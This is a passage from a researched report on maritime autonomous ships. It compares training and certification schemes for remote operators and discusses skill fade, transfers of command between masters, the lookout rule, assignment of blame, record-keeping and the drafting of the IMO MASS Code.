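Diagnosing faults is harder to teach because one fault often masks another. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in *CMOROC Appendix E*, expect senior navigators to interpret errors correctly when one causes another. On the *Royal Majesty*, a loose cable put the receiver into dead reckoning, which made the autopilot's position alarm useless. An officer who knew only what each alarm meant would have had nothing to react to. Training should therefore include faults that set off no alarm or the wrong one.

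When something goes wrong on a ship, a cyber incident is another possible cause. MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* cover firewalls, returning to an earlier version of the software, and "cauterisation", in which a security system isolates part of the network. Officers have to know which ship functions are lost when that happens. Otherwise, if the isolation blanks the radar picture, they may waste minutes looking for a fault in the radar.

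The schemes cover managing several ships in less detail. The tables by Jung and colleagues list the same competences for a fleet supervisor as for a senior navigator who controls one ship directly. MCA includes setting priorities and assigning staff. A company should add exercises in which two ships call for attention at once, or in which an officer has to give different orders to sister ships without mixing them up.

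### How the schemes compare

Under the MCA's guidance note, a remote operator needs the certificate that the same job would require on a crewed workboat, along with training in remote operations, cyber security, radio, and the particular centre and vessel. The owner has to find and fill any gaps in the candidate's knowledge. The note recommends refreshing the training "as required", which leaves the owner to decide how often.

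MCA is testing a voluntary scheme, the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), while the guidance note stays in place. MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) sets out the scheme's three phases. After a first course, the candidate receives an operational-level certificate and may keep a navigational watch from a centre. The candidate then gains experience, completes a record book of tasks, and obtains testimonials from the master and the company. A second course leads to the management-level certificate. Under MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025), only someone at that level may serve as master.

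The pilot covers uncrewed vessels less than 24 metres long and below 500 gross tons. Candidates need a commercial certificate before they start, and the MCA accepts certain fishing officers' certificates as well as merchant ones.

Jung and colleagues propose much longer training. Their basic programme would take 15 weeks of courses and 15 weeks in service, and the advanced one 15 weeks of courses and 8 in service. Completing both would take an officer 53 weeks, on top of the STCW certificates needed for entry. Jung and colleagues reach no firm conclusions about emergencies, especially evacuating a ferry.

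Jung and colleagues assign monitoring to the remote navigator and reserve direct control for the senior navigator, yet their list for the remote navigator includes taking over manual control "in all situations". The centre therefore has to decide who may steer. If it allows only the senior navigator to do so, the takeover time has to include the time needed to fetch that person.

The classification society DNV offers a competence standard and a matching certification scheme. DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping* lists Kongsberg Maritime, Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority as partners. Kongsberg and Wilhelmsen, which helped write the standard, own Massterly, a future employer of certified supervisors. They know the work well, but they also benefit from a standard their staff can easily meet.

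DNV's *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021) covers training, time spent in a centre, assessment and recertification. Relevant experience from another industry may replace the time in a centre, case by case. DNV's *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021) is no longer active, and a later edition dates from October 2022, so companies should check which edition they have. DNV's *Certification bodies and examination centres of persons* still lists the certification scheme among its frameworks.

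Chapter 14 of the IMO Code is the only one of these texts that governments have agreed on internationally. Under the Code, remote operators at any level should be qualified to at least the STCW level, train in remote operations, show that they can do their assigned job, and become familiar with each ship before working on it. Officers on board should have additional training in the ship's new systems and hold drills with the remote operators. The Code does not specify the number of training hours, the form of examination, or how often refresher training should take place.

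| Scheme | Entry | Levels | Assessment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Code | At least STCW level | All | The officer demonstrates competence; governments choose how | In effect, non-mandatory |
| MCA guidance note | Certificate for a crewed workboat | Same as on a crewed workboat | The owner must ensure competence | Guidance for uncrewed workboats |
| MCA pilot | Commercial certificate | Operational and management | Approved courses, record book, testimonials | Voluntary pilot |
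| Jung and colleagues | STCW certificate | Operational and management | Examinations for each module | Proposal |
| DNV | Earlier competence counts | Extra notations for particular kinds of operation | Independent examination and certificate | Voluntary industry scheme |

The assessments are weaker than the lists of subjects. In the management-level tables, MCA expects an operator to act when an automatic system exceeds safe limits. Candidates can show this through one or more of an approved course, a simulator, practical training or an examination, so a candidate could in principle pass without ever taking over a ship. There is also no time limit, so an officer who needs four minutes to act passes as easily as one who needs one, provided the vessel in the exercise stays safe. A company can correct this cheaply by testing candidates in a simulator against the response time it has assumed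 for its own route.

These schemes are also mainly for people ashore, and the British pilot scheme leaves out crewed vessels for now. A company running a ship like *Genbu*, with its supervisors on the bridge, therefore has the Code's call for "relevant additional training" to work from, but must write most of the course itself. The parts of the MCA's syllabus on system limits, sensor errors and steering modes would be a good start.

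### Does a remote operator need to have been to sea?

Under the IMO Code, most remote operators will have been to sea, because an STCW certificate requires sea time. However, the Code's wording is "to a level not less than" STCW requires, which a government could read as permission to accept an equivalent qualification earned without sea time.

The case for sea experience is partly that it gives supervisors ship sense and teaches them how other crews behave. When a fishing boat slows and turns for no visible reason, someone who has worked near fishing fleets may guess that it is hauling its nets and won't get out of the way. Another argument is that sea experience gives supervisors legitimacy. A master on board has to act quickly on a warning from shore, and may hesitate if the person giving it has never stood a watch in bad weather. The Massterly engineer who supervised three ships thought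 that talking with their crews made the arrangement work.

The finding by Jung and colleagues, which is often cited in support of this case, is weaker evidence than it seems. It concerns what operators need to know, and people could learn much of that without going to sea.

One argument against requiring sea time is that supervisors deal with screens, data links and software faults that a cadet may never meet on a conventional ship. A year at sea also includes a lot of cargo work and maintenance. The requirement shuts out people who would make good supervisors but can't leave home for months, and the industry is already short of officers. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

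IMO is having a similar argument about conventional officers. The United States, Japan, Israel, and a group led by Brazil proposed letting simulator training replace part of the sea service required for a first certificate. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* records the February 2026 debate. Supporters pointed out that simulators can expose trainees to more kinds of ship and more emergencies, and can help those who struggle to find a place on a ship. Opponents thought that only time at sea develops the judgement and leadership an officer needs. India considered a change premature without robust evidence. The delegates noted that they would need safety evidence that the two kinds of training are equivalent, and passed the proposals to a working group.

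That evidence is missing for remote operators too. Veitch and colleagues ran sessions long enough to compare reactions to a critical event, but probably too short to test the advantages claimed for sea experience, such as noticing that the waves are becoming dangerous for a particular ship. A better test would give people with and without sea time the same simulator course, then have both groups supervise a full night watch that includes a fishing fleet, worsening weather and a boat the system has missed.

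Until somebody runs that test, it seems wise to require sea experience of anyone who decides how a large ship manoeuvres. The case for dropping the requirement rests on one small experiment, and a mistake could be very expensive. The requirement is harder to defend for someone who supervises a small survey craft in sheltered water, or who watches data links and machinery alarms with a qualified navigator at the next desk.

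### Renewing a certificate from ashore

Officers who move to a control room have no recent sea service to show when their certificates need renewing five years later. The IMO Code lets governments count remote experience as equivalent to sea service for renewal. Britain's MCA already does so, recognising watchkeeping from a control centre as an acceptable alternative occupation.

Without such a rule, officers ashore would have to return to sea or lose their certificates, and few would take the job. But the rule lets a master who moves ashore at 35 renew every five years until retirement without boarding a ship again. The Code does not require governments to limit such a certificate to shore work, so on paper this master might still be qualified to command a conventional ship at 60.

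Governments could avoid this by marking the renewed certificate as valid for remote operations only, and removing the restriction after a supervised period on board. A company can also send its remote operators to sea for a week or two each year on the ships they supervise. They would see what the cameras don't show and meet the crews they talk to. No study described here has measured whether this improves their supervision.

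### Where the next experienced officers will come from

The renewal rule keeps experienced officers in the job but doesn't produce new ones. MarineLink's *BIMCO, ICS Report Warns of Possible Shortage of STCW Certified Officers* (2026) reports that two shipowners' organisations estimate the world fleet is short of 39,100 certified officers in 2026, up from their 2021 estimate of 26,240. They also estimate that the fleet will need another 113,735 officers by 2030, or about 22,700 a year. In 2021, they forecast that it would need about 89,000 more officers by 2026.

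A company can work out how many posts at sea it needs to keep its control room staffed:

posts at sea = posts ashore × years at sea before moving / years ashore afterwards

In a hypothetical centre with 40 posts, officers spend 5 years at sea and then 20 ashore. Two people leave the centre each year, and each replacement needs 5 years at sea first, so the company needs 10 posts at sea at any time. If only half of the officers at sea later want to work ashore, it needs 20. The number will vary, but any company that insists on sea experience will need some posts at sea. A company with no officers at sea will have to hire people whom other companies have trained, which stops working once those companies have no officers at sea either.

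Posts at sea also have to provide the right experience. A cadet who spends 12 months on a ship that navigates itself can record 12 months of sea service but may have handled very few encounters with other ships. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

The remedy is to count what trainees do as well as how long they are on board. A company could require each trainee to handle, say, 200 encounters with other ships from the first bearing to the return to course, including some at night and in fog, though the number is a guess. Automated ships could be good places to get this experience, because the system can check for mistakes while the trainee steers. But the trainee has to be left in charge of the navigation even when the system could do it, and that won't happen unless the company puts it in its orders.

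### Which skills fade first

Experienced officers also lose skills they don't use, which is called skill fade. The standard summary of the research, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combined 189 results from 53 articles. Within a day of training, people had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread). After more than a year without practice, they had lost 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person below about 92% of the scores recorded before the gap.

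Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, and skill at tasks that required accuracy faded more than skill at those that required speed. The averages come from very different tasks, so they are a poor basis for predicting how far a particular officer's skills will decline. An officer with ten years at sea has practised far more than a typical participant in an experiment and will probably lose the skill more slowly.

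Airline pilots are a closer comparison. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

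This fits the meta-analysis and suggests that most officers will remember how to put the ship into manual and turn her, but may be slower to work out from a few bearings which vessel is the threat, or to realise that the position on the screen is false. A refresher should therefore cover more than an hour of manual steering, which is the skill that least needs practice.

Casner and colleagues did not follow the same pilots over time, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. The comparison with ships is also imperfect, because pilots still fly many take-offs and landings by hand, while a ship's officer may go for weeks without manoeuvring by hand. Skill at close manoeuvring in harbour may fade more than the pilots' flying skills did, since it depends on knowing how a particular heavy ship responds to wind and current.

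Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on the mental tasks. The study can't show which caused the other, but it gives companies another reason to have officers predict the system's next manoeuvre during quiet hours, since doing so may protect both their attention and their skill.

Evidence of skill loss on ships comes mostly from officers' own accounts. For *From captain to button-presser* (2022), Veitch and colleagues interviewed operators of highly automated ferries. The title suggests a loss of status as well as practice, and the two may be connected, because an officer who thinks the job is just pressing a button has little reason to maintain other skills. Interviews can show how officers experience this change, but not how much skill they have lost. Ferries also offer unusually frequent opportunities for practice. On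 a ferry that docks 20 times a day, doing every tenth docking by hand gives officers two manual dockings a day, while an ocean-going ship may berth only twice a month.

The clearest published rule on staying in practice is in the British pilot scheme. To keep the certificate valid, a remote operator must work at least 400 hours on at least 50 days within five years and complete a refresher course. This averages 80 hours a year, or ten eight-hour shifts. However, an operator could work all 400 hours in the first ten weeks, do no more for over four and a half years, and still meet the requirement for hours. The operator could also spend all 400 hours watching, since the MCA counts time on duty regardless of how much of it is spent in control. Someone who has left the industry can recertify with 300 hours over 40 days in the previous five years, plus an assessment.

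A company should therefore limit the time between watches as well as set a total. It could require a senior officer to check anyone who has been away for three months before they return to a watch alone.

### A worked refresher plan

The plan below is for an officer who spends 26 weeks a year on watch aboard a ship with an autonomous navigation system and a support centre ashore. A remote operator could follow nearly the same plan, but would give the orders over the data link.

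| Exercise | How often | Time a year | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle one encounter by hand, from the first bearing to the return to course | Every watch, if traffic and sea room allow | Part of the watch | Experiments in which a spell of manual control improved the detection of failures; the frequency is judgement |
| Track the ship's position for an hour without looking at the satellite position | Weekly | 26 hours, on watch | The pilots' trouble with tracking position; the interval is judgement |
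| Drill with the centre: lost data link, failed steering or a fallback state | Monthly | 6 hours | The Code asks for joint drills; the interval and the choice of faults are judgement |
| Simulator session with unannounced failures | Every six months | 8 hours | Experiments on pilots' reactions to surprises; the interval is judgement |

The first two exercises take place during ordinary watches, so the plan adds about 14 hours a year. The company would also need to pay for the simulator and travel to it. On a watch reduced to one person, the master or another officer should come to the bridge for the monthly drill, so that someone keeps a lookout while the officer practises.

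The instructor might start the simulator session with a quiet coastal passage at night. After half an hour, the satellite position begins to drift by half a mile an hour, the average rate on the *Royal Majesty*, and no alert sounds. A radar range to a headland would reveal the error. Later, a wooden boat shows a light but has no symbol on the display. Finally, the ship does not respond to an order to turn because the autopilot is still on, and the instructor notes whether the officer's first action is to switch to manual.

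During a training exercise, the officer shouldn't know which failures are coming, or whether there will be any. In 2013 Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when an emergency arrived in the form they knew from training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied more between pilots. An officer who repeats the same exercise every six months may be learning to handle that exercise rather than an unexpected failure.

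In each case the instructor records how long the officer took to notice the problem, and asks the officer to describe the traffic before giving the first order. The company can gradually replace the guesses in the plan with these results. If officers take much longer to find the false position after six months than they did straight after training, the company should hold the session more often. If their times haven't changed after two years, it can try a longer interval.

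An officer who responds too slowly in an exercise should practise and repeat it before standing another watch alone. If several officers fail the same exercise, more training may not help, because the company may have assumed a response time that its officers can't meet. In that case, the system has to alert them earlier, or they have to stay closer to the controls.

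## Assigning command, lookout duty and responsibility

A well-trained, alert officer close to the controls can still do nothing because someone else seems to be in charge. This rarely happens on a conventional ship, because one master commands for weeks or months and sleeps near the bridge. Once some of the work moves ashore, a company has to decide who commands, from where, and exactly when responsibility passes to the next person.

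### One master at a time

Under the IMO Code, a human master is always responsible for the ship's safe operation, however much of the work the system does, and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is.

The master of a crewed ship such as *Genbu* would keep command under these rules. Officers in a support centre could advise the master or operate some of the ship's functions, but they could take command only if no one was on board.

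IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records a disagreement over whether the master must be on board. One delegation thought the master's overriding authority implied this, whatever the technology, but the group had already accepted that the master might be ashore. It agreed that a master can delegate certain tasks, but not the overriding responsibility and authority. So a master can let an officer approve the system's avoiding turns, but still has to answer for the choice of officer and the orders given. A court gave the captain of the *NCL Salten* a suspended sentence even though he had been off watch for five hours when the ship ran ashore.

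The delegates also discussed what would happen if a master ashore lost the connection to a ship with people on board. One suggestion was that a qualified person on board could take on the master's tasks until the connection returned. Others thought qualifications alone would not be enough. The Code avoids the problem by requiring the master to be on board whenever anyone else is.

Read literally, that rule is hard to apply to ships that normally sail with no one aboard. Under another chapter of the Code, these ships should have a plan for helping people in distress, and anyone they pick up should be able to talk to the centre. But survivors count as people on board, so the master should be there too, which is impossible in mid-ocean. The same problem arises when a technician boards to repair a camera or a pilot boards to guide the ship into port. A company should ask the flag state, the country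 where the ship is registered, to put the exceptions in writing before the first voyage.

Moving the master ashore also divides command into shifts, because a master who works in a centre goes home each day. If a new master takes over every eight hours, command changes hands 29 times in a ten-day voyage. Some delegates in the joint group warned that frequent changes could make it hard for a master to exercise authority, though they noted that ferries already work this way. Alternatively, one master could stay in command for the whole voyage and be on call at home, but the Code mentions only the ship and a centre as locations for the master, and the master should be able to receive alerts at all times.

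### A voyage with four masters

An imaginary cargo ship has a crew in harbour but crosses the ocean with no one aboard. The departure master takes the ship out to sea, then leaves with the crew by boat, and command passes to a master at a centre ashore. At two in the morning, command passes to a master at a second centre, where it is daytime. Near the destination, an arrival master boards with a harbour crew.

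In the first transfer, the departure master should keep command while on board but should not still hold it in the boat, which is neither the ship nor a centre. The procedure has to specify when command passes to the centre's master, such as when the departure master steps off the ladder and the centre's master says "I have command". The ship should be in open water with no traffic nearby, so that a misunderstanding does no harm.

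The Code has separate provisions for transferring command (responsibility for the ship) and control (the technical ability to operate it). Before taking command, a new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to gain situation awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. When control is transferred, all necessary information should be transferred with it. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which place that is. The ship should never be without control during the switch.

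The Code does not require command and control to be transferred together. Suppose control passes to the second centre while the crossing ship from the earlier example is six miles away.

| Time | Distance to the other ship | Event | Who can steer | Who is in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 6 miles | Control switches to the second centre | Second centre | First centre |
| 02:04 | 4.6 miles | A camera fails and the system asks for help | Second centre | First centre |
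| Just before 02:06 | 4 miles | The turn to starboard is due | Second centre | First centre |
| 02:08 | 3.2 miles | The second centre's master finishes the briefing and accepts command | Second centre | Second centre |
| 02:17 | 0 | The ships collide if neither has turned | | |

For eight minutes, one master can steer the ship while another, who can't, is still responsible for it. Both see the request for help, and each has a good reason to think the other will deal with it. The crew of the USS *John S McCain* became confused while moving control between two stations on the same ship, whereas these two masters may be on different continents.

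A safer procedure costs little. The intervals here are judgement.

1. Postpone the transfer if the ship will have to avoid another vessel within the next 30 minutes.
2. Let the incoming master watch the same screens for ten minutes, then describe the traffic and the next manoeuvre aloud.
3. Pass command and control together, on a spoken phrase that the other master repeats, and record the time at both centres.
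4. If the incoming master does not accept within a minute, leave both with the outgoing master.
5. Keep the outgoing master at the desk for another ten minutes to answer questions.

The Code doesn't list what the briefing should contain. The accidents described earlier suggest some of it.

| What to hand over | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The ship's position, checked against an independent source | The new master accepts a false position, as relieving officers did on the *Royal Majesty* |
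| Nearby ships and the next planned manoeuvre | The new master mistakes a correct turn for an error and reverses it |
| The mode of each function, and which place has control | An order has no effect and nobody knows why |
| Failed sensors and the state of the data link | The new master trusts a picture with a gap in it |
| The available fallback state, and how long it stays safe here | The ship stops and drifts towards a shoal |

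The provision on transferring command covers transfers to a centre, within a centre and between centres. It doesn't cover the last transfer in this voyage, from a centre to a master who boards the ship. That may be the voyage's riskiest transfer, because the ship is near land and the arrival master has just climbed aboard from a moving boat. A company should use the same briefing for it.

A fire alarm at the first centre would leave no time for a briefing. Under the Code, control should still pass safely, so a centre needs either a named backup master who has been following the ship or a fallback state that lasts long enough for a briefing.

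### Lookout by sight and hearing

Whoever is in command has to make sure that someone keeps a lookout. Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every vessel to keep one at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" in the circumstances. The lookout must allow a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. Governments agreed on this wording in 1972, when everyone could assume that the people keeping the lookout would be on board.

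The argument that cameras and microphones can satisfy the rule starts from its wording, which places the duty on the vessel and does not say where a person has to stand. On this reading, an officer ashore who watches a camera picture is using sight. International rules already accept electronic hearing, since a ship with a fully enclosed bridge normally carries equipment that lets the officer hear other ships' signals and tell their direction. A thermal camera may also find a swimmer at night whom no lookout would see.

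The opposing argument is based on the same sentence, which lists sight and hearing first and then adds all other means. This order suggests that instruments supplement the human senses and can't replace them. If a picture on a screen counts as sight, it is hard to say why a radar picture doesn't, and the words "by sight" would then add almost nothing. A lookout who relies on cameras and microphones can also miss a wooden boat that is only two pixels wide on the screen, or faint sounds masked by the wind.

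The case for cameras is strongest when a person is watching the pictures. It is much weaker when software analyses them and alerts an officer only after finding something, as it would on a bridge left empty in mid-ocean, because nobody is using sight or hearing until the software detects a danger. A company defending this arrangement would have to argue that software can see in the sense the rule intends.

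The Code requires ships to comply with the collision regulations and gives them no privilege over conventional ships, but it doesn't specify whether cameras satisfy Rule 5. It lets remote operators keep a watch without being on board, and it lets a government treat a remote centre as "a directly associated location" to the bridge. The phrase comes from the STCW watchkeeping rules, which require the officer to be on the bridge or somewhere directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. A government that uses this option can count an officer in a centre far from the ship as being at their post.

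That settles where the officer may be, but not whether the lookout is good enough. A non-mandatory code can't change the collision regulations, which are a treaty. For ships of special construction, the regulations let a flag state relax only some requirements on lights, shapes and sound signals. After a collision, a court in another country could decide that a ship had no proper lookout even though its flag state had approved the arrangement. A company is in a stronger legal position if a person watches the pictures continuously and someone has compared that person's performance with a lookout's on the same water.

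Rule 5 also matters for supervisors on the bridge. STCW lets the officer be the sole lookout only in daylight, and only if conditions allow. A company that wants one person on the night watch therefore needs its government to accept the system as a substitute for the second lookout. An officer who does paperwork while the system navigates isn't keeping a lookout, however good the system is.

### Two companies and several governments

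A shipping company must already have a safety management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities that inspectors check. Under the Code, this system should also cover any remote operations centre. The company should also document how it divides tasks between itself, the ship and the centre, and preserve the master's overriding authority.

A separate company may run the centre instead. That company can have its own safety management system to supplement the ship's, with one certificate for the company and another for each centre. The centre also needs a certificate for each ship it operates, which sets out how the two systems work together.

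| Organisation | What it decides | What its people may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping company | Repairs, schedule, choice of centre | What the operators struggled with last night |
| Centre company | Rosters, desks, number of ships per officer | The physical state of the ship's sensors |
| Manufacturer | How the system detects, decides and alerts | How tired or busy the officers are |
| Flag state | Approval, certificates and minimum crew | Daily practice at a centre abroad |
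| Coastal state | Conditions for entering its ports and, within limits, its waters | What the ship's system recorded |

Suppose salt builds up on the starboard camera. An operator at the centre notices the blurred picture and reports it to a manager there. The camera belongs to the shipping company, which would have to delay the ship to clean it. The master has the authority to stop the ship, but works for the company that runs the centre, which may lose its contract if its masters cause delays. Everyone has followed procedure, but the ship sails on without a clear camera view to starboard. The contract between the companies should state that the master can slow or stop the ship without asking either company, and that operators can report defects directly to the shipping company's safety manager.

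If the centre is in another country, a second government is involved. Some delegates in IMO's joint group were concerned about how a flag state would oversee such a centre, and one pointed out that a centre, unlike a ship, can't count as an extension of the flag state's territory. IMO's legal committee had identified no specific legal obstacle, but thought the two governments would need an arrangement. The joint group took the matter no further. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written by Kasimatis for DNV, lists the division of responsibility between ship, master and centre among the remaining questions. DNV sells assurance services for such ships, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this uncertainty.

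### Who takes the blame

If the organisations leave a duty unassigned, the supervisor may be punished when no one carries it out. This concern rests on four premises.

1. The Code makes one person responsible at all times, and expects the people on watch always to be able to take over.
2. People who monitor a reliable system for hours notice less and respond later, whatever their instructions.
3. Designers and managers decide how early the alerts come, what the screen shows and how many ships share an officer.
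4. After an accident, it is easy to show that an alert sounded and the officer responded too late. It is much harder to show that a manager's decision two years earlier made this likely.

If all four hold, courts and employers will tend to punish supervisors for failures that others built into the job. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

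The first and third premises are plainly true, and the experiments and accidents described earlier support the second. The fourth is less certain, because accident investigators often look for causes beyond the officer. On the *Royal Majesty*, they also blamed the company's training and the design of the bridge. But investigators don't hand out punishments. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, which they criticised for its poor oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have prevented the failure she was punished for, but the punishment was much more one-sided than the findings.

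Collision law may add to the pressure to blame the supervisor. Under the international convention of 1910, a ship's owner pays for a collision in proportion to the ship's fault, but if the collision is accidental or its cause is uncertain, each side bears its own losses. An owner whose ship has been hit by an autonomous one therefore has a reason to look for a human mistake, and a late response to an alert is easier to prove than a software fault. The supervisor's employer would usually pay the damages, but the supervisor could still lose a certificate or face prosecution.

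The main argument against sharing responsibility is that it can easily leave no one responsible. A master who will have to answer for an accident has a reason to refuse to sail with a blurred camera, and an owner who expects that refusal has a reason to have the camera cleaned. Without that responsibility, the master would lose a strong ground for refusing.

This works only if the owner listens. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, because she had sailed with her bow doors open, which the master could not see from the bridge. Everyone knew who was responsible for the ship, yet the company's managers had turned down requests from its masters for indicator lights that would show whether the doors were closed. The inquiry condemned the company's management and suspended the master's certificate for a year, but a manslaughter case against the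 company collapsed.

So it makes sense to name one master, provided that person can stop the ship, refuse to supervise another ship and get defects repaired. Blame should depend on whether the supervisor had the time, information and authority to prevent the accident. In the earlier head-on encounter, the officer doing paperwork responded 30 seconds too late to an alert at three miles. A company that knew these figures and still allowed paperwork on that stretch had accepted in advance that the officer would respond too late.

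### What the records could settle

Such a judgement depends on records. Under the Code, systems should log enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including any remote operations and automated decisions. The log should last at least 30 days, and the data should be retrievable on board after an accident.

Good logs could show when the system first detected the other ship, when the alert reached the centre, what was on the officer's screen, and what the officer's other ships were doing at that moment. Information about those other ships is easy to lose because it is in the records of ships that had no accident. The centre should therefore preserve the logs of every ship the officer was supervising.

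Records need to show who had control before an impact as well as at the moment it happened. In 2022 American regulators examined 16 crashes of Teslas into stopped emergency and road maintenance vehicles, and found that the driver-assistance system had given up control less than a second before impact on average. Anyone reading a log of only the last second would get the impression that people had been driving. The ship's clock and the centre's also need to agree. If they differ by 40 seconds, an officer who responded ten seconds before the deadline can appear to have been 30 seconds late.

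Thirty days of records is enough to investigate an accident that everyone notices, but not to discover that the system has been failing to detect boats on the same coast for six months. The 1910 convention also allows two years for bringing a collision claim, so a company should keep records of alerts, takeovers and transfers of command for at least two years.

Under the Code, the flag state and marine investigators can obtain the records on request. In IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the classification societies' association proposed wording that would have added port and coastal states. The adopted text omits this wording. It also gives the officer no right to the records, although the company that holds them may have an interest in blaming the officer. Unions could ask for that right in employment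 contracts.

Even a complete log can't show what an officer understood. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* would have looked like careful work in such a log.

### How the human element chapter lost its name

Earlier drafts of the Code had a chapter called "Human Element". In March 2025 a group drafted a proposal to rewrite it. The group included the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, the transport workers' federation ITF, the Nautical Institute, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains their draft and their reasons for each change.

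So the shipmasters and unions were among those who proposed dropping the name. By then, IMO had moved human-centred design to another chapter and agreed that the International Labour Organization should handle labour and social questions about remote operators. The sponsors thought the remaining material was about manning and training, and that having one chapter on the human element had led to gaps and duplication. They wanted IMO to check the whole Code against its human element checklist instead.

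The table compares the texts. IMO puts wording in square brackets until delegates agree on it.

| Subject | Earlier draft | March 2025 proposal | Adopted Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Human Element | Manning and Training | Manning, Training and Watchkeeping |
| Crew and remote operators | Crew on board can overrule remote operators on safety (in brackets) | Clear lines of authority and responsibility | As proposed |
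| Master's place when people are on board | On board (in brackets) | On board | As proposed |
| Several masters on one voyage | Allowed | Allowed if the government approves the manning | Allowed, without that condition |
| Taking command remotely | No provision | Time to become familiar with ship and centre | Also time to gain situation awareness |
| Limits of the data link | No provision | Consider them when setting the crew | Only a general reference to technology and degraded states |
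| Danger of relying too much on automation | Named among operators' competences | General training requirement | General training requirement |
| Crew list that includes remote operators | Included | Included | Left out |
| Remote work counted towards renewing a certificate | Included (in brackets) | Deleted as unnecessary | Included |

Most of the proposal on command survived. The biggest concession seems to be the crew's power to overrule people ashore, which the sponsors themselves gave up. They thought authority based purely on location would cause confusion, and preferred to let governments decide which tasks must stay on board, such as checking that an enclosed space is safe to enter. The master must now be on board whenever crew members are, which limits how much authority the crew lost.

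The removal of the reference to over-reliance matters more. It was the only item in the earlier competence list that named the failure behind the *Royal Majesty* grounding, and a general duty to train people doesn't require a company to cover it. However, the adopted text includes a provision that watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive, which the March 2025 draft lacked.

The sponsors also asked whether one master may command several ships at once. Another session of the joint group had supported this in principle, but nobody had worked out the conditions. The sponsors wanted to postpone the question until governments had some experience with the Code. The adopted text allows only one master per ship at a time but does not limit how many ships a master may command. A master ashore with three ships would be responsible for all of them at all times, including when two need help at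 once.

### Criticism since adoption, and the next phase

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, criticises a late draft of the Code from the standpoint of the law of the sea. She argues that human oversight contradicts the idea of an autonomous ship, and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted definition weakens this objection. It calls equipment autonomous if it can determine its own actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and such equipment can still have a supervisor. Rewording the definition won't answer the harder question of whether the supervisor can do what the Code expects.

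Her point about pollution is narrower. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution as something people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly". Pollution caused by a machine alone might fall outside this definition, but "indirectly" should include people who send out an autonomous ship, and the ship always has a human master.

A foreign ship has a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, but loses it if she collects information to the detriment of that country's security. Friedman is concerned that a ship that records everything around her with cameras and sends the recordings to a centre abroad may appear to be doing this. A company should know what its ship records near a foreign coast and who receives it, and the master in command at the time should be able to explain it.

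Governments will collect evidence on the Code in an experience-building phase before they make it mandatory. They will submit data on how the Code works, and IMO will use it to identify where changes are needed, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that delegates drafted a framework for this phase in May 2026. The Coast Guard expects the safety committee to finalise the framework at its December 2026 session, but IMO's plan for that session is only to re-establish the working group that will develop it.

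The framework will determine whether anyone learns how command from shore works in practice. Accident reports alone won't be enough, because most confused transfers will end without a collision. Governments would need to ask companies to report every transfer of command, how long command and control were in different places, and how many ships each master commanded at the time.

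## Testing whether the arrangement works

Before its ship sails, a company has to decide whether the watch is safe, so the data that governments collect in the experience-building phase will come too late. The company can analyse the arrangement on paper, try it in a simulator, try it at sea with people ready to step in, and then monitor it in service.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
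|---|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | Unassigned tasks, missing procedures, ways an order could do harm | How often anything goes wrong, and what people do under pressure |
| Simulator trial | How long officers take, what they notice, which mistakes are common | Rare failures, habits that take months to form, faults nobody programmed |
| Supervised trial at sea | Glare, salt on cameras, weak data links, nuisance alerts | Emergencies too dangerous to stage |
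| Monitoring in service | Slow changes in behaviour, unusual combinations of events | Problems that leave no record |

The IMO Code's approval process runs roughly from preliminary design through testing to final approval and operation, though the steps may overlap. The Code recommends simulation before a full-scale test, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing".

### Searching for unsafe actions on paper

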